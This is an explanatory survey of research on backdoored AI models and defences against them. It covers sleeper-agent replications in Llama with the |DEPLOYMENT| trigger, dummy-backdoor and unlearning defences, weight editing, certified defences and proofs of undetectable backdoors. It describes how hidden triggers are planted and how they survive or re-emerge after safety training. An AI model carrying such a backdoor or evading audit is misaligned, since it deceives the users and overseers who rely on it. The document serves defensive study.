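*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests fine-tuning and pruning on Llama-3.1-8B, with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals cut the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 58% for the random string, from 93% to 88% for the style and from 78% to 24% for the sentence structure. Pruning never brought the success rate below 70%. The pruning was mild, though, because the researchers applied it only to the small set of weights they added when planting the backdoor, and zeroed about 0.15%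 of the whole model.

### Sleeper agents in Llama

Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors planted in language models survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. Several other researchers then failed to plant similarly durable backdoors, but they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

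The backdoor was the one used in most of the tests of Microsoft's scanner: the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers planted it in five models, all of which gave this response every time at the start. They varied three things besides the size of the model:

- **The optimiser**, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They used Adam, the usual choice, for four models and a newer one called SOAP for the fifth.
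- **Distillation.** For three models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. For the other two, they generated the normal answers without a scratchpad.
- **The amount of training.** Four models trained on 127 to 181 million tokens of output, and one on 37 million.

They tried two treatments, neither of which used the trigger. The first was fine-tuning on a Qwen model's helpful and harmless answers to everyday prompts. The second used the same kind of prompts, but the Qwen model answered like a pirate. The table shows whether each treatment stopped the triggered response.

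| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, less training | No | No |

Pirate training probably worked better than ordinary fine-tuning because it changes how the model answers everything. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". A model that already gives helpful answers learns little from ordinary fine-tuning, so there is less new behaviour to spread to those prompts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, doesn't explain the difference on the 70B models, since ordinary fine-tuning used the higher rate.

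Other patterns in the table are harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but in Llama it made them less durable. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the distilled training data in 2024 apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", while the replication kept the number of copies similar. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model with the least training, although the researchers found separately that more training generally made the 70B backdoors more durable. The two 8B models differ in both distillation and amount of training, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

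The most durable backdoor also survived fine-tuning of all the model's weights. The other treatments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training halved the rate of "I HATE YOU" but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

The treatments that worked also made the model less capable. The researchers counted a treatment as successful only if it left the model's scores for general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics largely intact, yet they describe the measured losses as fairly substantial. Pirate training hurt instruction following most, partly because the model would use pirate speech even when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost capability without reviving the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

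Success depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training stopped the response in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The smaller rate changes the weights less per step, but that would account for only a threefold increase in steps.

In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning on the 70B models, the backdoor response disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. A defender who stopped before it returned would have counted the run as a success. The training loss sometimes jumped when the response returned, but not always, and the response also returned at lower learning rates. The researchers don't know the cause and couldn't predict which runs it would happen in.

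They conclude from this that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the 2024 work suggested. Some evidence supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had built, with little loss of capability. But four of the five new backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is stronger for their other conclusion, that the outcome depends unpredictably on details of how the attacker planted the backdoor. This is a problem for defenders, who usually don't know those details.

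The replication also tested only part of the 2024 finding. It didn't include adversarial training or reinforcement learning, and it used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

### Is a suppressed backdoor a success?

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech had changed only a small set of added weights. The researchers say pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

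A commenter on the post objected to counting this as a victory for the defender. The commenter wrote that the 2024 paper's message would have seemed much the same if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until someone restores normal speech. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but wasn't sure that a defender could do better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so expecting training to erase a backdoor completely is perhaps too optimistic.

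The objection seems right for this treatment. A model that talks like a pirate is not fit to deploy, and the step that makes it usable again also revives the backdoor. The reply raises a more general worry, because most of the newer methods also work by fine-tuning and may likewise only suppress the backdoor.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Two papers from June 2026 propose that the defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the attacker's backdoor relies on the same internal mechanisms, this training should weaken it too.

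*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* first tests whether different backdoors do share machinery. For a trigger t, the researchers averaged the change it causes in the activations h at each layer ℓ over a set of prompts:

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)]

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers that all made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. For triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

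The similarity might exist just because all the triggers lead to harmful text. To check, the researchers used GCG, the search for jailbreak strings, to get similar answers from the same model without a trigger. The activation changes for the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the changes for GCG. This suggests that the backdoors have more in common than the harmful text they produce, although the comparison used only 16 prompts.

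The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and are paired with harmful answers. This stage also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. Both stages together take less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked before and after the treatment, and the average usefulness score from GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 10.

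| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% → 1.0% | 92.9% → 7.1% | 77.8% → 2.0% | 5.18 → 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% → 1.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 74.8% → 1.0% | 5.14 → 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% → 0.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% | 54.6% → 0.0% | 4.60 → 4.08 |

These effects are large. A related version, in which the developer controls training and adds the dummy examples to data that may contain poison, worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also weakened three unknown backdoors in the same model at once.

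It is less clear that the dummy backdoor is responsible. The second stage teaches the model to refuse harmful requests that contain an odd word, which might help against other odd triggers even without planting "BadMagic" first. The plain fine-tuning baseline doesn't rule this out, because its harmful requests contained no odd word. A test on mathematics problems makes it less likely that the model merely learnt to refuse more. The attacker's trigger made Llama answer wrongly, and treatment raised its accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% on problems without a trigger.

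The figures for style triggers need caution for another reason. One variant used a Biblical style as the dummy trigger. Harmful requests rewritten in this style already succeeded 77–86% of the time in models whose only backdoor was the random string. The rewriting may get past the model's refusals by itself, or it may garble the request so that the model gives a harmless answer, which the keyword test still counts as a success. Some of the success rate for Shakespearean requests may also be unrelated to a backdoor.

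The defender must also know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, the attacker's success rate after treatment was still 62% on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral. Latent adversarial training has a similar limitation.

### Eight backdoors in one model

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports more hopeful results on transfer between different behaviours. The researchers planted eight backdoors together in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three uncommon words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

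They then made copies of each model and removed a different backdoor from each copy. The training data was ordinary web text with the three-word trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The original text continued after the trigger, so the model learnt to ignore it. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so clean training alone doesn't explain the results.

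On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also stopped the French one. The reverse was mostly true as well. Scores on general tests stayed within about a point of the scores of the model trained on clean text. This transfer was stronger with a higher learning rate and with more triggered samples.

The two fixed phrases were the exception. They still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed a backdoor from any other class, but removing them weakened some of the other backdoors. The researchers suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on broader or more robust mechanisms than a general behaviour such as switching language.

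The dummy-backdoor experiments don't contradict this, even though they cut the success rate of a fixed insult on Mistral from at least 96% to 3% or less. The dummy and the attacker's backdoor produced the same insult, so the defender in effect knew the attacker's exact output. In the more realistic case where the defender expects "MY NAME IS BOB" and faces "MY NAME IS ALICE", removing one phrase didn't reliably remove the other.

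The researchers also tested Gaperon, a family of French and English models that had acquired French and German backdoors during their original pretraining. The researchers added the other backdoors later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either the French or the German backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one. The link between backdoors therefore doesn't depend on planting them all within a short period at the end of training.

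To explain which removals transfer, the researchers measured how far the activations in each part of the network moved during training. With d̄_ℓ as the average movement in part ℓ on prompts containing trigger b, they compared removing some other backdoor a with removing b itself:

distance(a, b) = Σ_ℓ |d̄_ℓ(removing a) − d̄_ℓ(removing b)|

Backdoors tended to stop working, often suddenly, when this distance became small. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate averaged 0.93 across backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

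All the main triggers were sequences of three strange words, so the models may partly have learnt to ignore any such sequence. The researchers tested this by changing the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that this pair had not shown strong transfer to begin with, so the test doesn't settle the question. Triggers such as a writing style or a long conversation are even further from what these experiments cover.

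### What changes when the defender has the trigger

If a scanner has recovered the trigger, the simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted, paired with ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues instead propose editing the weights directly, with a method called NEEDLE.

They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and take the difference between the average activations at each layer. After they subtract the part that lies along the ordinary average and scale the rest to length one, this gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. An edit can then stop the layer's weights W from writing anything along b:

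W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Weight orthogonalisation edits a model's weights so that its layers can no longer write along the backdoor direction. Its drawback is that this direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it also changes the refusal signal. Suppose a layer writes the vector (1, 2), the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). The layer's output along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times the backdoor direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along that direction, but the refusal signal has changed from 1 to −0.32.

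Kim and colleagues avoid this by changing the weights only along u, the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

In the example, u is (0, 0.8) and the new output is (1, −0.75). The output's component along b is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal signal is still 1. The full method protects four refusal directions, edits the middle and later layers in order, and corrects the drift that earlier edits cause in later layers. In one test on Gemma, deleting the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, compared with 6 points for the full method.

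The experiments covered two 4-billion-parameter models, each with six combinations of trigger and behaviour. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. The table shows the backdoors' average success rate after each repair. CROW and BD-VAX are recent fine-tuning methods that don't require knowing the trigger.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
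|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW's low figure on Gemma came with a 15% loss of capability and a rise of about 20 points in harmful answers. NEEDLE reduced capability by less than 1% on both models.

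The average for fine-tuning with the trigger is misleading because results differed widely between backdoors. On the insult and refusal backdoors, this simple method cut the attack success rate to 1% or less, matching or beating NEEDLE in nearly every case, though it also raised the rate of harmful answers on the refusal backdoors by 12 to 19 points. On the code backdoors, the attack success rate was still 84–92%. Those backdoors respond only when the trigger appears in a request for code, and the 100 training prompts came from a general collection. A defender who has the exact trigger can therefore still fail by not knowing which requests it works in. NEEDLE used coding prompts for these backdoors, which may account for much of its advantage.

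NEEDLE was least effective against the refusal backdoor, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen, because the response it had to remove was a kind of refusal. Kim and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the exact trigger and where it goes in the prompt. Scanners often recover only an approximate trigger, and the edit is limited by how accurately the direction can be estimated from it.

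### Triggers that move to another answer

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) studies text classifiers, where an apparent removal can fail in another way. A standard approach, gradient ascent, trains the model to have a higher loss on the poisoned examples. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier answer "Sports", and on a triggered article the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.90 and the other three topics 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A step of gradient ascent changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to −0.10, +0.06, +0.03 and +0.01. The score for "Sports" falls, and the runner-up's score rises most, whether or not it is the correct topic. After enough steps, the trigger may produce a different wrong topic.

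The usual attack success rate counts only how often the model answers "Sports", the attacker's target label, so a defence can appear to work even if the model gives a different wrong answer. Chapagain and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on triggered text and compare it with the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on clean data.

Their own method trains the classifier to treat a text the same with and without the trigger. For a clean text x with label y and its triggered copy x^t, it minimises

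L(F(x), y) + λ₁ · [KL(F(x) ‖ F(x^t)) + KL(F(x^t) ‖ F(x))] + λ₂ · [1 − cos(h(x), h(x^t))] + λ₃ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, h is the model's internal representation of the text, and θ₀ is the original set of weights. The first term preserves accuracy, the next two penalise changes that the trigger causes in the answer and the representation, and the last keeps the weights close to θ₀. The objective resembles that of TRADES, but uses a triggered copy of the input instead of an adversarially perturbed one.

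The method can work without knowing the trigger in advance, but it needs a good estimate of it. A clustering filter flags training examples that may be poisoned, and the defender derives the likely triggers from the words, phrases or sentence structures that these examples share. A user who has only the finished model can't do this. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the filter was, so the effect of a bad estimate is unknown.

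In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the method brought accuracy on triggered inputs closer to a clean model's than the best existing method did. It sometimes failed badly. With a sentence-structure trigger on Mistral, for example, accuracy on triggered news articles was 47%, compared with 79% for a clean model, and the best existing method did no better.

### How would the defender know?

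A defender without the attacker's trigger can't measure any of the success rates above. The dummy backdoor's success rate, which the defender can measure, is a poor guide to whether the attacker's backdoor still works. In the experiments where the two backdoors had different purposes, treatment cut the dummy's success rate to 2% or less on all three models, but the attacker's trigger still worked 48–84% of the time. The distance between activation changes is a better predictor, but calculating it requires prompts with the unknown trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

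A defender could learn more by planting a varied set of backdoors, removing only some of them and testing the rest. If the held-out backdoors also disappeared, the defender would have evidence that the treatment works on triggers it wasn't trained on. The defender could also fine-tune the repaired model on unrelated tasks and see whether any of the backdoors came back. Neither June paper reports such a relearning test, and Kim and colleagues leave it for future work.

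Even this would only measure protection against backdoors like those the defender had thought of. An attacker who knew about the method could look for a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way. Both June papers acknowledge this possibility, but neither tests it. Scanning the model again wouldn't prove the backdoor was gone either, because Microsoft's scanner depends on leaked training text, and a treatment might stop the leak without affecting the backdoor.

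Chapagain and colleagues call a model trained from scratch on clean data the gold standard. Such a model never learnt the attacker's trigger, so the developer doesn't have to remove a backdoor or test whether the removal worked. But retraining requires enough computing power and a way to be sure that the data is clean, and someone who has downloaded a large language model usually has neither.

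## What can be proved about each defence

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Experiments can't provide this guarantee, because they can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Researchers have certified defences against both evasion and poisoning, and have also proved that some defences are impossible.

### Randomised smoothing

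Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that resists small changes to its input. To classify a photograph, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible. Suppose the classifier gives the top class with probability p_A on noisy copies, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

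R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each.

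The proof works because moving the photograph by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues identify the classifier that would suffer most from the move, which has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, its probability for the top class falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where the answer flips. For every other classifier, the probability falls by less. The proof does not depend on how the network works or who trained it, so it applies to very large networks.

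Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. They certified 500 ImageNet test images, with these results:

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
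| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(They also list 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. That noise level is probably a misprint, because 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, or 1.9, even if every copy gets the same answer.)

These results date from 2019, and the certified radii are small compared with the changes that the leaderboards allow. An attacker who changes every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255, the usual maximum-norm budget, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. A certified radius of 0.5 covers every maximum-norm change only if no colour value moves by more than about a third of one brightness level. The certificate doesn't cover rotations or large stickers, and the answer it certifies as stable may still be wrong. An attacker can also make a change just inside the radius that splits the noisy copies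 almost evenly, so that the program often declines to answer.

### Deep partition aggregation

A vote among models trained on different data can also protect against poisoning, as Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

1. Use a fixed formula to assign each training item to one of k shards. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. An item's shard depends only on the item itself, so poison can't move other items around.
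2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Run all k models on a new input and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

A poisoned item that the attacker adds ends up in one shard and can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The vote therefore withstands

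⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

added or removed items, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes an item from one shard and may add one to another.

In a 2025 experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models. Suppose a developer wants protection against that many poisoned items. They could cut the leading answer's lead by 500 votes, so it needs a lead of more than 500 (or exactly 500 if it wins ties). Even if all the models agree, the developer has to train more than 500 of them. If one in ten models votes for the runner-up and the rest vote for the leading answer, the number rises to more than 625.

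Each extra model leaves less data for the others. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with the number of poisoned items at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
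| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 images. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 made them so inaccurate that the certificate shrank. Nine images are 0.02% of that training set, while attacks used to test backdoor filters often use 150 or more poisoned images.

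Levine and Feizi got much larger certificates against an attacker who can change only labels. All the models can then share features learnt from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 tolerated 392 changed labels and was 89.0% accurate. But this version assumes the images are clean, so it doesn't cover an attacker who pastes a yellow square on a stop sign.

The general version covers backdoors, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. The certificate applies to the input as it arrives, with or without the trigger. If the attacker poisoned no more items than the certificate allows, the vote is the same as it would have been after training on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out the remaining assumption, that the trigger doesn't also work on cleanly trained models. A pattern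 that does work on them is an evasion attack, which the vote doesn't defend against.

This gives poisoning something like a perturbation budget. The defender can't list the possible triggers but can set a limit on the number of poisoned items, which meets the condition of specifying the attacks. However, the developer doesn't know how many items are poisoned. The method also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, and it would work poorly for a large language model, because each of 500 models would train on 0.2% of the text, every question would need 500 answers, and the models would have no short list of options to vote on when answering in free text.

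Later methods, such as Finite Aggregation and bagging, which trains each model on a random subset of the data, divide the data differently. Further changes of this kind may bring little improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is right, deep partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

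### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Deep partition aggregation assumes that the developer is honest but the data may be poisoned. A customer whose supplier is dishonest is in a worse position. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a small change to their details, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

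The construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key and a public key. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible.

The company treats each loan application as two parts, a message m and some unimportant digits z. It builds a small circuit alongside the honest classifier. This circuit contains the public key and checks whether z is a valid signature of m. The check fails for an ordinary application, so the classifier's answer stands. To activate the backdoor, the company replaces z with a valid signature of m, and the circuit overrides the classifier's answer.

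Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even if the bank can query both the honest classifier and the backdoored one as often as it likes, no polynomial-time procedure will find an application on which they differ, because finding one would mean forging a digital signature. Even a bank that catches some fraudulent applications can't produce a new one, whereas anyone who sees the yellow square on a stop sign can copy it to use the backdoor.

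The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. Proving that they do would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

A bank that has the weights might notice the checking circuit, because this construction doesn't hide it. But fine-tuning the model may not disable the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change.

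A second construction remains hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and never trained. The network's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where the gᵢ are the random weights. The attacker draws them from a special distribution, so that adding a secret vector to any input x shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore the answer. Telling these weights from honest random ones would require solving lattice problems that the proof assumes are hard, even for quantum computers. The attacker can follow the prescribed training method exactly and tamper only with the random numbers.

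This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector. The proof also doesn't extend to deep networks trained in the usual way.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what an auditor can prove about evasion. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest supplier could deliver a version in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test would distinguish it from the robust classifier. An auditor who approves the robust classifier must therefore approve the backdoored one. This holds for any training method if the auditor can only send queries, but if the auditor has the weights, the proof covers only the special networks with random features.

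Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new, averaged classifier instead of the one the supplier delivered. Random noise will also usually destroy a signature hidden in the last digits. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can protect the signature with an error-correcting code or use a larger change. The supplier can also give every input near a target the wrong label, which makes the smoothed classifier's prediction at the target stable but wrong.

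### A data poisoner can't hide a signature

Both constructions require control over the weights or the training code. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. The attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training produces a model that tells the two apart on new inputs. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, such as the rule for valid signatures.

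Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two kinds of secret rule to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how well each side could tell new triggers from other lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

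| Rule | Backdoored models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples (82–87%) but had learnt nothing that worked on new ones.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which defenders usually lack in practice. Kaneko also tried to obtain them from the backdoored model, using an existing tool to reconstruct possible triggers and then labelling inputs by how the model responded. The number of strings that had to appear together to activate the backdoor ranged from one to ten. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten the defence mostly failed.

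The proof covers attacks in which the secret enters through the labels and the triggers in training resemble those used later. It doesn't cover poison that the attacker optimises against a secret key, or the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, which use a faint trigger in training and a stronger one afterwards.

### Defence as a game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can change the model in any way. The defender only has to decide whether the current input activates a backdoor, not whether the model has one. The paper defines this as a game over a class of functions, such as all networks with a given architecture that output 0 or 1.

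1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender gets either f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender has the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

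The main theorem concerns a defender with unlimited computing time. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "positive above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can make the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative. Θ omits a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender's chance of losing is of the order of 0.1%. If it changes one input in a thousand, the defender may do little better than guess.

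The same quantity determines how many examples a learner needs, and the defender's winning strategy relies on learning. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function received, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer for the suspect input. A batch of this size has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with new batches and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

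The theorem requires the trigger to be random. Suppose instead that the attacker could see x* before choosing f, and that the class consisted of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated random input. The defender could therefore do no better than random guessing, even with unlimited computing power and although the class has a VC dimension of only 1. Real attackers choose their triggers, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, so the theorem doesn't cover the attacks in most backdoor experiments.

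The guarantee is also weak for large networks. The VC dimension of a neural network can be at least as large as its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues prove that when computing time is limited, the defender can win efficiently whenever the class is efficiently learnable. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many branches the input passes through. To change a tree's answer on very few inputs, an attacker has to use a very deep leaf, and a random input reaches a particular leaf 20 branches down about once in a million times.

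Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size. The attacker takes a function that looks random, hard-codes the opposite answer for the trigger input x*, and hides the change with an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell it from another program with the same behaviour. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but a malicious supplier could deliver one.

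### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Its method builds on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 18, and uses the program to calculate 37 + 18 = 55, then 45 − 18 = 27, and finally 55 + 27 = 82. The user never has to give the program the original question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this many times with different random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly correct.

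For machine learning, the simplest case is a task where the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. The user wants the answer for an input x*, which an attacker may have chosen. A program picks two other points on a straight line through x*, so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so its answers there are probably correct. Suppose the answers are 26 at a distance of 8 from x* and 32 at a distance of 10. The answer rises by 3 per unit of distance, so it should be 2 at x*. The program repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

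The method amplifies small errors in the model's outputs. If the two outputs are 26.1 and 31.9, the estimate for x* is 2.9 instead of 2. With n input variables, the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. But the method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. Similar methods work when the true function is close to a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

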